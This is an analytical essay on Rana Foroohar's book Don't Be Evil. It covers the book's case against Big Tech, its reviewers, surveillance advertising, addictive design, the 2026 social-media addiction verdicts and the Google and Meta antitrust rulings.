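# Rana Foroohar's Don't Be Evil: its case against Big Tech, its critics and its remedies

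## The book, its author and its reception

*Don't Be Evil* is a 2019 book by Rana Foroohar, a business columnist at the Financial Times, about the power the largest American technology companies have gained over markets, personal data and politics. The title comes from Google's early motto. Foroohar's main targets are Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Apple, the companies most people mean by "Big Tech", and she often adds Netflix to form the acronym FAANG. She argues that these companies abandoned their original ideals, that they depend on extracting data from their users, and that they have become monopolies like the nineteenth-century railroads.

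Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the book in the United States on 5 November 2019, according to the publisher's page for *Don't Be Evil* (2019). Its American subtitle was *How Big Tech Betrayed Its Founding Principles—and All of Us*. Allen Lane published it in Britain with the subtitle *The Case Against Big Tech*, and Penguin's e-book of *Don't Be Evil* (2019) is dated 7 November. The publisher has since used the British subtitle in North America too, so both subtitles refer to the same book.

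### Foroohar and the origin of the book

Foroohar spent thirteen years at Newsweek as an editor and foreign correspondent and then ran business and economics coverage at Time, according to her biography on Penguin's page for *Don't Be Evil*. She is global business columnist and an associate editor at the Financial Times, and CNN's global economic analyst. Her previous book, *Makers and Takers* (2016), was about the growth of finance at the expense of the rest of the American economy. It clearly influenced *Don't Be Evil*, in which she repeatedly compares the technology companies to the banks of 2008. The Irish Times' review of the book highlights her phrase for Big Tech, "the apex of financialisation".

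Foroohar also worked briefly in the technology industry before the crash of 2000, but reviewers disagree about her job. The Irish Times' reviewer says she worked in technology venture capital, while the reviewer for UnHerd (2019), a British opinion site, says she worked for a dotcom start-up. A reader on the Goodreads page for Foroohar's *Don't Be Evil* (2019) remembers her employer as the firm that invested in his own start-up in the late 1990s, which supports the venture capital account.

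In *Evil is Baked into Big Tech's Business Plan*, an interview with Lynn Parramore for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Foroohar said two things prompted the book. One was a McKinsey statistic on how much corporate wealth a small group of data-rich firms hold. The other was a credit-card bill full of small App Store charges that her ten-year-old son had run up in a football game. Most of her argument comes from one or the other, as an economic case about concentration or a moral case about products that people, especially children, find hard to put down.

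### The thesis and the fourteen chapters

Foroohar blames Big Tech's business model for the harm she describes. "Evil was baked into the business plan", she writes of Google, in a passage that several reviewers quote. In her account, a company gives a service away, or sells it cheaply, and collects data about its users. It earns money from that data, mostly through advertising, so it has reason to keep people on the service for as long as possible and to make it habit-forming. The service also tends to get more useful as it grows, so one or two firms end up with most of the market. Those firms can then buy or copy their rivals, lobby governments and move profits offshore. Foroohar thinks this harms the public through fewer start-ups, a weaker press, anxious and distracted users, and elections that are easier to manipulate. Her claim that these problems share one cause is the book's most ambitious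 and the hardest to test, since a reader could accept the argument about competition and reject the one about psychology, or the reverse.

The chapter titles of Foroohar's *Don't be evil* (2019), as listed in a library catalogue, follow that order fairly closely. After an opening "summary of the case", four chapters tell the history: "The valley of the kings", "Advertising and its discontents", "Party like it's 1999" and "Darkness rises". In a long Goodreads review, Athan Tolis reads the last of these as the story of how Google lost its innocence, including its campaign to weaken patent protection. Chapter 6, "A slot machine in your pocket", covers the psychology of phones and apps. "The network effect", "The Uberization of everything" and "The new monopolists" deal with the growth of platforms, insecure gig work and competition law. In chapter 10, "Too fast to fail", which WBUR's *'Don't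 Be Evil'* (2019) reprints in part, Foroohar asks whether Big Tech could help cause the next financial crisis. The remaining chapters cover lobbying ("In the swamp"), elections ("2016: The year it all changed"), rivalry with China ("A new world war") and, last, her reforms ("How not to be evil").

Foroohar tells much of this through scenes. In an extract that the Idler ran as its *Book of the Week* (2019), she recalls a press meeting with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, at Davos in 2007. The journalists in the room were worried about their own livelihoods. She asked how people would find out what was going on if companies like Google drove newspapers out of business, and whether the real issue was democracy. Page replied that Google had a lot of people thinking about that. The anecdote is slight evidence, since it rests on one remark remembered twelve years later, but it shows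 that she is offended by engineers' confidence that a political question is a technical one they are already dealing with.

### The concepts behind the argument

A *platform* is a service through which other parties meet, trade or publish. Google's search engine connects websites with readers, and Amazon's marketplace connects shops with shoppers. Amazon also sells its own goods there, competing with the shops it hosts. Much of the monopoly argument starts from that double role.

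Google and Facebook charge their users nothing and earn their money from *targeted advertising*, which is chosen for each person using data about their behaviour. A search engine can sell advertisers the attention of someone who looked up running shoes this morning, whereas a newspaper sells them its readership as a whole.

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the term *surveillance capitalism* for the wider practice of profiting by recording, predicting and influencing what people do. According to ProMarket, a blog of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, she coined it in 2014 to describe a new economic order as well as a violation of privacy. Recording and predicting alone would be market research on an enormous scale, but Zuboff and Foroohar both think that the platforms also steer people.

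The *network effect* is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Nobody wants to be the only person on a messaging app, and once a million others have joined, it is hard to leave by yourself. Foroohar illustrated the result in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, saying that if Google went down, most people would take a walk, drink some coffee and check back before they would use Bing. Her example is slightly different, because search improves through data from millions of queries, which Google uses to learn which results people want, and not because your friends use it too. People may also stay partly out of habit or because Google is better. The distinction matters later because the case under competition law is weaker against a firm that keeps its users by being better than against one that keeps them because everyone else is already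 there.

That law, in the United States, has for decades been based on the *consumer welfare standard*, which tests whether a company's conduct harms consumers, mainly through price, output, quality or innovation. Foroohar told Fitch, more bluntly, that the legal system sees no problem as long as prices stay down. This describes the test too narrowly, since it also covers harm to quality and innovation. Her complaint is stronger as a description of practice, because price is the easiest of these things to measure and a price test has nothing to measure when a service is free. She wants the law to consider the welfare of citizens, which would include effects on workers, small businesses and the health of democracy. Such a standard would cover more kinds of harm, but judges would find it much harder to apply consistently.

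### Whose ideas, and which side

Foroohar combines other writers' work and credits them openly. She takes the account of surveillance capitalism from Zuboff, and the argument that a company should not own a network and also much of the commerce on it from Lina Khan, then a young legal scholar and later chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She relies on Jonathan Taplin's *Move Fast and Break Things* for what the platforms did to music and entertainment. She interviewed Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who turned against it in *Zucked*. She also draws on *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, on the unfairness of automated scoring.

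Foroohar also sits on the board of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that works to break up monopolies, particularly online ones. The Irish Times' reviewer calls it the advisory board. Barry Lynn founded the institute, and Tolis notes that Khan did her early work under him. The publisher discloses Foroohar's board seat in the North American biography for *Don't Be Evil* (2021), but the British biography omits it while including her life membership of the Council on Foreign Relations.

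None of this makes Foroohar's evidence wrong, but the chapter on competition law comes from someone with a declared position on what the law should be, and her allies supplied a fair part of the theory. She told Fitch that independent voices on technology had become hard to find because so many academics work as paid consultants for the industry. A board seat at a campaign group is a different kind of interest from a consultancy fee, but readers who question the academics' independence on these grounds should also question hers.

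### Reception

Porchlight Books, a bookseller that specialises in business titles, named *Don't Be Evil* its Business Book of the Year for 2019, according to Foroohar's page for the book. Foreign Affairs and the Evening Standard listed it among their best books of the year, according to the publisher's Canadian page, and the British editions carry a label from the Times as a current affairs book of the year. ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, also chose it and called it an "incisive indictment". The choice is mildly surprising because Foroohar blames the Chicago school of thought for narrowing competition law, though the blog's writers speak only for themselves.

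Some of the praise for the book should carry less weight because it comes from Foroohar's allies. The publisher's pages and her own carry endorsements from Zuboff, O'Neil, McNamee and Taplin, whose work she builds on, and from Lynn, whose institute has her on its board. Two others, from the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the historian Niall Ferguson, at least come from people who seldom agree. Porchlight's award and Porchlight Books' review, *Don't Be Evil*, amount to one opinion, and the reviewer also complains that Facebook took three months to let the company change the name on its profile.

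Independent reviewers were favourable on the whole. John Naughton, who reviewed the book for the Observer, calls it a "masterful critique" in *How "Don't Be Evil" panned out*. Penguin's *Praise for Don't Be Evil* quotes James Marriott of the Times, who found the book frightening and "well-marshalled", but publishers choose such quotations, so any reservations he had would not appear there. The Irish Times' reviewer judged it an important book with many valuable footnotes, but said that Foroohar "hits some strange notes" and has little to say about Ireland, where several of these companies have held profits. Phil Simon, in *Don't Be Evil by Rana Foroohar*, gave it four stars out of five and pointed out that she describes Uber as profitable when it was losing billions. He also doubted that Netflix belongs with the other four FAANG companies, and thought Microsoft far more powerful. That objection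 is fair, because investors coined the FAANG label for fast-rising shares and it doesn't suit a study of monopoly.

The sharpest criticism came from UnHerd, whose reviewer found the book readable and thoroughly researched but thought Foroohar credits technology with almost supernatural powers. Foroohar likens the smartphone to magic and contrasts it with older inventions such as the car and the light bulb. In response, the reviewer asks how many people could explain how a power station works. The reviewer had also pencilled a note beside the title of the chapter on 2016, saying that this was only the year Foroohar stopped liking what technology did. In *Why Big Tech Companies Can't Stop Being 'Evil'* (2019), The Federalist's reviewer, writing from the American right, admired her case on competition but called her "a bit credulous" on addiction.

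Ordinary readers had other complaints. On Goodreads, about two thirds of some 1,100 ratings give the book four or five stars, and the average is a little above 3.8. One reviewer, who gave it two and a half, found it "very one sided" and said the first half held nothing new for anyone who had read Zuboff or O'Neil. Another found the middle repetitive, but then decided that Foroohar was building up evidence for a larger case. Even Tolis, an enthusiast who cheerfully calls the book a polemic, thought its history of competition law unimpressive and recommended Tim Wu instead. The charge of repetition seems right about the individual ideas. But Foroohar adds financial reporting on debt, share buybacks and lobbying, which readers who already knew the subject tended to single out.

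Apart from Simon's correction, these reviewers judged the book by its argument and prose and did not test its figures. Their disagreements with Foroohar are therefore mostly about how to interpret facts that both sides accept. She holds the design of the firms' products responsible, while the reviewers at UnHerd and The Federalist put more of the responsibility on people's own choices about what they play and how they vote. UnHerd's reviewer also sees nothing very new in a free service funded by advertisers, since magazines did much the same. Foroohar replies that users of a free service give up data in exchange, on terms they cannot see, so a monopoly can harm them without charging them money. The Federalist's reviewer thought most of her remedies practical and one or two fanciful, while UnHerd's objected that she would end up asking the same companies to police political speech. One Goodreads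 reader who liked her policies expected them to work only until the political mood swung back to free markets and new monopolies grew up around new technologies.

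## Advertising, personal data and habit-forming design

Foroohar's account of the betrayal in her American subtitle starts with a paper that Google's founders wrote as doctoral students at Stanford. The Federalist's reviewer, retelling the book, says the founders had kept their work secret, which annoyed the faculty, until a mentor persuaded them to publish some of it. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) is nearly all about engineering, but Foroohar is interested in an appendix of a few paragraphs called "Advertising and Mixed Motives".

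### What Brin and Page wrote

The appendix's first example is a search for "cellular phone". Google's prototype ranked a study of how phone calls distract drivers near the top because PageRank, the founders' formula, scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. Brin and Page remark that a search engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble defending that result to its advertisers. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

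Page and Brin worried more about hidden favouritism than about advertisements. OpenText, an earlier search company, had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the uproar helped end its search business. A subtler company could slightly raise its friends' scores and lower its competitors', and users would hardly notice. They had also found that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage in searches for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

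Foroohar summarised this fairly to Fitch. But she told Parramore that the appendix concerns targeted advertising, and that Brin and Page at first considered such advertising "evil". The words "targeted" and "evil" do not appear in the appendix, and it does not mention personal data. The airline's advertisement depended on the query, not on who typed it. Elsewhere in the paper, Brin and Page write favourably about personalisation. They planned to use a searcher's location, and they had experimented with tilting PageRank towards a user's own homepage or bookmarks. Page's biographical note lists "personal data mining" among his research interests. The founders may have objected to targeted advertising elsewhere, but this paper is not evidence that they did.

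The appendix is better evidence for Foroohar's argument about monopoly. The worry about friends and competitors closely resembles her later charge that Google steered users away from Yelp and Foundem and towards its own results. She also told Fitch she was shocked by how few people discuss the paper's implications. Battelle (2007), for one, had done so long before. He reprinted the appendix in a blog post, *For What It's Worth*, because the number of advertisements in Google's results was gradually increasing.

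### Investors, the flotation and Naughton's objection

Foroohar blames investors for Google's turn to advertising based on personal data. She told Fitch that Google was preparing for its 2004 stock-market flotation and needed a persuasive account of how it would make money, and that venture capitalists pushed for this model. Eric Schmidt, an industry veteran from Sun Microsystems, arrived to run the company. According to The Federalist's summary of her account, Google also copied GoTo.com, an older search company that sold placement to advertisers. Foroohar says Google eventually decided that being a little evil might not be so bad.

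That last line is her paraphrase, and no document supports it. She has somewhat better evidence that Google planned ahead. Foroohar told Fitch that one of her sources had interviewed for a lobbying job there in the early 2000s, and that the company already wanted free access to data, light regulation and patent rules that suited its business. She therefore dismisses executives who tell Congress that they could not have imagined where they would end up. One person's memory of a job interview is weak evidence for so broad a charge, though it at least concerns the company's intentions.

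Naughton, the Observer's reviewer, thinks instead that companies behave this way whatever their founders intend, so there was little to betray. The appendix supports his view. It opens with the observation that advertising was already the main business model for commercial search engines, so anyone who turned a search engine into a company would have faced the same pressure. UnHerd's reviewer, a self-described "cynical old Marxist", goes further, saying that users of a free service were never its customers and that even paying customers' interests conflict with the seller's.

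Foroohar's phrase about evil being baked into the business plan fits Naughton's view better than it fits her subtitle's charge of betrayal, which requires that Google's founders could have done otherwise. They could have charged for searches or stayed at the university, but some other company would probably have sold the advertisements. Naughton explains the industry better, but Foroohar's complaint about the founders is still fair, because they clearly described a conflict of interest and then grew rich from it.

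### How the data earns money

In 1998 Google learned from only a few trusted users, who could rate its search results. Brin and Page used the saved ratings to see how a change in the ranking formula would have affected past searches. Google later began recording what all its users do, so it doesn't need to ask them for ratings.

Suppose someone is planning a walking holiday. Searching is free, so they search a lot, and the company records what they typed, which results they opened and roughly where they were. It compares that record with millions of others to estimate how likely this person is to click on each available advertisement. An automatic auction then fills the space on the page. In a simplified version, a bootmaker offers $1 for a click and an insurer offers $2, but the walker has a 3% chance of clicking on the boots and a 1% chance of clicking on the insurance. The bootmaker wins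 because its advertisement brings in 3 cents on average and the insurer's brings in only 2. The company records whether the walker clicked and uses the result to make its next estimate slightly better.

A better estimate raises revenue without more advertisements, so the company has a reason to collect data before it knows how it will use it. Each extra minute that a person stays also lets the company sell more advertising space and record more behaviour. Foroohar's single-cause argument depends on this link between advertising and habit-forming design.

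Google mostly sells advertising space and keeps the personal data, which is worth more while rivals lack it. Parramore's description of Google as selling the data to the highest bidder is therefore common but not quite right. Google's profits are also weaker evidence of the power to influence people than Foroohar and Zuboff suppose. An advertiser may pay for a click from a walker who was already going to buy the advertised boots, in which case Google has predicted the purchase and charged for it without changing the walker's mind.

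### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

*Captology*, from "computers as persuasive technologies", is the study of how computers can change what people think and do. The psychologist B.J. Fogg founded the Stanford laboratory that made the field known. Foroohar told Fitch that captology developed there in the early 2000s and combined old casino techniques with newer findings from behavioural psychology. When the smartphone reached the market in 2007, she said, "everybody was off to the races". In the book she quotes the psychologist Richard Freed, who says the industry's money and this research together produced phones and games with "drug-like powers" over the young.

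The technique she stresses most is the variable reward. The slot machine has less in common with the famous experiments on salivating dogs, which both she and Fitch mention, than with later ones by B.F. Skinner and others, in which an animal pressed a lever for food. The dogs only learned to expect food at a signal and did not have to do anything. If food arrives at every tenth press, the animal tends to pause after eating, and it gives up fairly soon once the food stops. If food arrives unpredictably, once in ten presses on average, any press could bring it, so the animal presses steadily and carries on long after the food has stopped. A gambler at a slot machine is in much the same position, and so, Foroohar argues, is someone who keeps checking a phone for likes and messages.

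The comparison with slot machines explains well why people keep checking their phones, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended the habit. Letters and email also arrive unpredictably, and nobody designed the post to be addictive. The comparison is also imperfect because a slot machine takes money at every play, while a glance at a phone takes a few seconds. To show intent, a critic has to point to choices a company could have made differently, such as when to send a notification or whether a feed ever ends, and to what its staff knew about the effects.

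### The $947.73 bill

Foroohar's main example is the App Store bill that helped prompt the book. Her son Alex was playing FIFA Mobile, which was free to start but offered him things to buy as he played, and he knew her App Store password. She told Fitch that the charges were for sums like $1.99, $3 or $5, and that she first thought a hacker had made them. UnHerd's reviewer, citing the book, puts the total on one credit-card bill at $947.73. If every charge was between $1.99 and $5, Alex made roughly 190 to 480 purchases. He told her, "I couldn't help it!" and described a kind of trance in which the game took over.

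At each step the design removes a moment when a child might stop and think. The game is free to start, each purchase is small, no cash changes hands, and someone else gets the bill later. The example is an awkward one for a book about advertising, because the $947.73 came from selling things to a child, although Foroohar told Fitch that such games also track their players, partly for advertisers. Habit-forming design can evidently be profitable without advertising, so a ban on targeted advertising would leave part of the incentive in place.

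The Federalist's reviewer notes that firmer parental discipline got the boy to quit the game, and wonders whether regulation is necessary if a family can solve the problem by itself. Nir Eyal and Cal Newport, who write about distraction, similarly put the burden on individuals to moderate their own use. The boy was also arguably not addicted in the usual medical sense, since he gave up the game when his mother insisted.

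The recovery of Foroohar's son is good evidence that some children can stop with help, but poor evidence of how many parents can give that help. It also leaves open whether the companies should have warned them. Foroohar stepped in because a bill arrived, and even she, a business journalist, had missed at least 190 purchases. A child who spends three hours a night on a free feed generates no bill, so his parents may never learn how the habit harms him.

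### The 2026 trials

A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, claiming that they had designed their services to hook young users. In March 2026, after almost seven weeks of trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent, according to the Daily Journal. It also found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. The jurors split ten to two on every question, Good Morning America reported, and California requires nine of twelve to agree in a civil case.

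The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It also found malice, which in California includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The totals were $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube, small sums for companies of their size. The verdict matters more as a guide to other juries, since it could influence thousands of similar lawsuits (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports Google's objection that YouTube is a streaming platform and "not a social media site". The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed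 in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

New Mexico's case was larger and rested on consumer protection law. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jury imposed a penalty of $375 million. State law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the penalty equals the maximum for 75,000 violations. The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*. Fortune (2026) compared the penalty with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, which averages $375 million about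 every sixteen hours. Meta said it would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported.

A judge then considered, without a jury, whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In August he ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories. The comparison fits public nuisance law, which courts have long used against polluters. But he did not make Meta change the algorithms that choose what each child sees next, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), because of free-speech law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The article adds that Meta will appeal this ruling as well.

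Most of the money has come from settlements. In August a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, and within days the company agreed to settle and to make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). A federal judge approved the deal, worth $17.1 billion to 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and much more than any jury had imposed.

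A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, was due in the autumn. It was only the second case brought by individuals to get that far, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026). Both companies settled during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* report. A company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether the claims were true.

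The verdicts support Foroohar most strongly on the companies' conduct. After weeks of evidence, jurors concluded that Meta and YouTube had disregarded a danger to young users and had not warned them of it. This weakens The Federalist's objection, since parents can only guard against a risk they know about. The verdicts are much weaker evidence on addiction itself. The Los Angeles jurors decided, on the balance of probabilities, whether two companies had wronged one woman, and a different jury could reasonably decide the other way about another user. The New Mexico judge came closer to Foroohar's general claim when he called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis, as quoted by The Piñon Post, but he was weighing the testimony of rival experts, which does not establish the size of the effect.

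Researchers also have trouble measuring the harm. If they compare heavy users with light ones, they cannot easily tell whether the apps make teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turn to the apps. They can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some volunteers to give up social media for a few weeks. But a teenager who quits while her friends stay may feel worse because she is left out, and a few weeks reveal little about the effects of years of use. Averages can also mislead. If most teenagers are unharmed and a few are badly harmed, the average effect will be small, even though the lawsuits will come from those few.

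### The argument about 2016

Foroohar's claim about democracy concerns adults rather than the young, and it requires extending the advertising model to politics. A campaign can use the same data to find persuadable voters and send each group a message that the others never see. In her chapter on 2016, Foroohar blames the platforms for much of what happened in the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. The platforms had also weakened the newspapers that might have checked campaign messages. Foroohar told Fitch that the platforms took most of the print media's advertising, though she admits that publishers were unwise not to demand payment for their work. Fitch says that over two thousand local American newspapers have closed since the rise of Google and Facebook.

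UnHerd's reviewer notes that Foroohar herself acknowledges the important roles Facebook, Twitter and Google played in the 2012 presidential election, when they worked for both sides. The reviewer argues that methods Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton had used became "dark" and "dirty" in her account only once Trump's campaign took them up. The reviewer also objects to her remark that Roger McNamee was shocked by the Brexit result, "as were most people", replying that more than 17 million people had voted for it.

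The reviewer also objects that Foroohar uses a ten-year-old boy as her model for how technology overrides judgment. Children cannot vote because nobody expects them to have an adult's judgment and self-control. The reviewer argues that adults who let themselves be talked into voting for something they don't believe are responsible for it, and that politicians should answer for exploiting their fears. The reviewer reluctantly agrees with Mark Zuckerberg, who called it almost "viscerally offensive" to suggest that people vote a certain way only because someone tricked them.

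The charge of a double standard is fair, but it doesn't make the methods harmless. UnHerd's reviewer dislikes them too, because they let a party avoid arguing for principles that could unite a majority. The cases also differed in consent, since Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people without their agreement. An adult with good judgment can still believe a false message if its sender is hidden and opponents can't see it and reply.

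Foroohar's argument is weakest when it moves from users' habits to their beliefs. Variable rewards may explain why someone opens Facebook forty times a day, but not how that person votes. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 American presidential election, so even a tiny effect could have changed the result. An effect that small would also be nearly impossible to detect, which makes her claim hard to prove or refute.

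The evidence is firmer on what Facebook told the public afterwards. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 a jury found Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the company's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The jury did not have to decide whether any of this changed any votes. But its finding strengthens the UnHerd reviewer's complaint about Foroohar's remedy, which would trust the same companies to police political messages.

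## Monopoly and financial risk

Foroohar told Parramore that monopoly "was always the aim" of the platform companies. As evidence she points to early writings by economists such as Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, who saw how far a data business could dominate its market. But a company can legally try to win its whole market. American judges let a firm keep a monopoly it earned with a better product and intervene only if it gained or kept its position by shutting rivals out, so Foroohar's case depends on how these companies won their markets.

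### From a lead to a monopoly

A search engine uses data from its users' queries to improve its results, so a lead in users tends to grow. The advantage is greatest for rare queries. If people look up an obscure car part ten times a month on Google and once a month on a smaller rival, the rival needs ten months to collect as much data on that query as Google collects in one.

A company with that kind of lead can also buy competitors that threaten it. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion, when Instagram had thirteen employees, and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. Venture capitalists and entrepreneurs told Foroohar that data analysis, smart cars and AI had become "dark zones" that no newcomer could enter. She told Fitch that a founder in one of these fields might build a company as a "talent farm", hoping that a tech giant would buy it for its staff.

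That prediction has held up poorly in AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic have grown into leading companies, although Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied much of their money. Some investors also back start-ups because they hope for a sale. Instagram might have grown into a serious rival to Facebook on its own, or it might have run out of money.

### The railway and the marketplace

Foroohar's husband was writing a book about the race to build railways to the American West, and she says the parallel with Amazon kept coming up at dinner. The railway barons first owned the lines, then the wagons, and eventually much of the coal and grain inside them. In the example she gave Fitch, a railway that owns coal charges a rival coal company 20% more for freight than it charges itself. If both mines dig coal for $10 a ton and freight normally costs $5, the rival pays $6 for freight and cannot sell below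 $16 without a loss. The railway can take the rival's customers by charging $15.90 and still make 90 cents a ton.

Amazon can get a similar result without charging a higher fee, by placing its own goods above a rival's. When Foroohar searched for school supplies for her son, she suspected that the top results had the best margins for Amazon. One search can't show that, though her complaint is partly that outsiders have no way to check. *How big tech is dragging us towards the next financial crash* (2019), an extract from the book in The Guardian, gives a better example. Amazon won a contract to supply 1,500 public agencies without guaranteeing fixed prices, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance calculated that one California school district would have paid 10–12% more by buying from Amazon. However, the institute campaigns for local businesses, and its calculation covers only one district.

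Chicago school economists have a good reply to the railway example. If a railway is the only route to market, it can raise freight charges for everyone and take most of the profit in coal without owning a mine. The railway would only lose money by ruining a rival mine that digs coal more cheaply. But this reasoning fails if something prevents the railway from raising its charges, or if the rival might one day build its own line. Both exceptions fit Google quite well. It charges websites nothing for ordinary search results, so it cannot take their profit by raising charges, and a popular specialist site could become the place where people start their searches.

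Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has long complained that Google places its own reviews first. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, lost most of its Google traffic within days of its launch in 2006. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, after finding that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had looked at similar conduct and closed its inquiry in 2013, because it thought Google's changes to its search results could plausibly have improved them for users. A shopper may well prefer to see a price on Google's own page. The two authorities disagreed mainly over whether Google's conduct was harmful.

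### What should count as harm

Lina Khan became known for her 2017 article "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox". She argued that judges almost never punish a company for selling too cheaply, because they require proof that it is likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. One of her examples is Diapers.com, an online nappy shop. Amazon cut its own nappy prices by up to 30%, bought the shop's owner in 2010 and closed the business in 2017. Parents got cheap nappies for a time but lost an alternative to Amazon, and other founders learned what might happen if they competed with it.

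Foroohar makes the same argument about free services. She compares the platforms and the banks to the narrow middle of an hourglass, where the owner charges for whatever passes through, and says Silicon Valley often takes data instead of money. She told Fitch that fewer start-ups were getting early funding, fewer companies were going public and incomes had stagnated while a few firms grew. She also repeats the scholars' point that prices fell in the age of the railway monopolies too.

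Defenders of the consumer welfare standard reply that it already covers such cases. Microsoft gave its web browser away, and an appeals court still ruled against it in 2001 for shutting out a rival browser. History also supports their warning against vaguer tests. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5% of local sales, largely to protect small shops. Judges have no common unit for weighing a grocer's livelihood against a poor family's food bill, and if they must do so, companies cannot predict what will be legal. A government could also use such a flexible standard against firms it dislikes.

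The defenders are also right that much of Foroohar's evidence of harm is thin. The number of companies on American stock exchanges peaked in the late 1990s, when Google had barely been founded, and the rate at which Americans start businesses had been falling since about 1980. Amazon, her main example, had nearly 800,000 employees at the end of 2019, which counts against a claim about lost jobs. Users also gain a great deal. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up all search engines for a year, and the median answer was about $17,500. That figure measures the value of search, however, and the same people might accept very little to switch from Google to Bing.

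Foroohar and Khan have the better argument about proof. Nobody can easily measure how much better search would have been if Google had faced a strong rival. If plaintiffs can rarely prove a harm, it will mostly go unpunished, even though the law recognises it.

### What the judges found

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google handled about 89% of American searches, and about 95% on phones. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. About half of American searches came through such deals. Google collected as much user data in thirteen months as Bing did in more than seventeen years. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but he found that the contracts denied rivals the queries they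 needed to improve.

Mehta also dealt with the problem that search is free to users. A 2020 Google study had concluded that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue, and Google had raised the price of text advertisements without considering competitors' prices. These findings strongly support Foroohar's view that a free service can conceal a monopoly, and Mehta made them under the existing standard. But in 2023 he had dismissed, for lack of evidence, the states' claim that Google harmed competition by demoting specialist sites such as Yelp. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed a cross-appeal in February.

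The ruling on advertising technology is the closest parallel to the railway. A news site manages its ad space with software called an ad server and sells that space through an exchange, which runs an auction each time a page loads. Google owned the leading ad server, the leading exchange and a large business that bought space for advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its exchange and ad server together, so that a site wanting live bids from the exchange also had to use the ad server. For years Google's exchange could also beat the best rival bid after the other exchanges had finished bidding. Google typically kept 20% of each sale on its exchange. Brinkema concluded that Google's conduct had harmed publishers and, in the end, their readers. She rejected a claim about advertisers' buying tools, and she did not find that Google's purchases of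 two advertising companies, DoubleClick and Admeld, were anticompetitive. Google said it would appeal against the part it had lost.

Foroohar's argument about Big Tech buying its rivals has done worst in court. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company in November 2025. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Meta's main competitor. Boasberg found that friends' posts now take up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Users mostly watch videos, as they do on TikTok and YouTube, and they turn to those two apps when Meta's are unavailable. He therefore included both in the market and concluded that Meta had no monopoly. He was also not persuaded that Meta had let its apps deteriorate. The FTC appealed in January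 2026.

Boasberg ruled for Meta on a narrow ground. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, so he did not need to decide whether it held one when it bought Instagram. Foroohar could fairly answer that if a market changes during a five-year lawsuit, the public has no remedy for what happened earlier. But TikTok's rise weakens her broader argument, because a newcomer took an enormous amount of attention from a company that supposedly could not be challenged.

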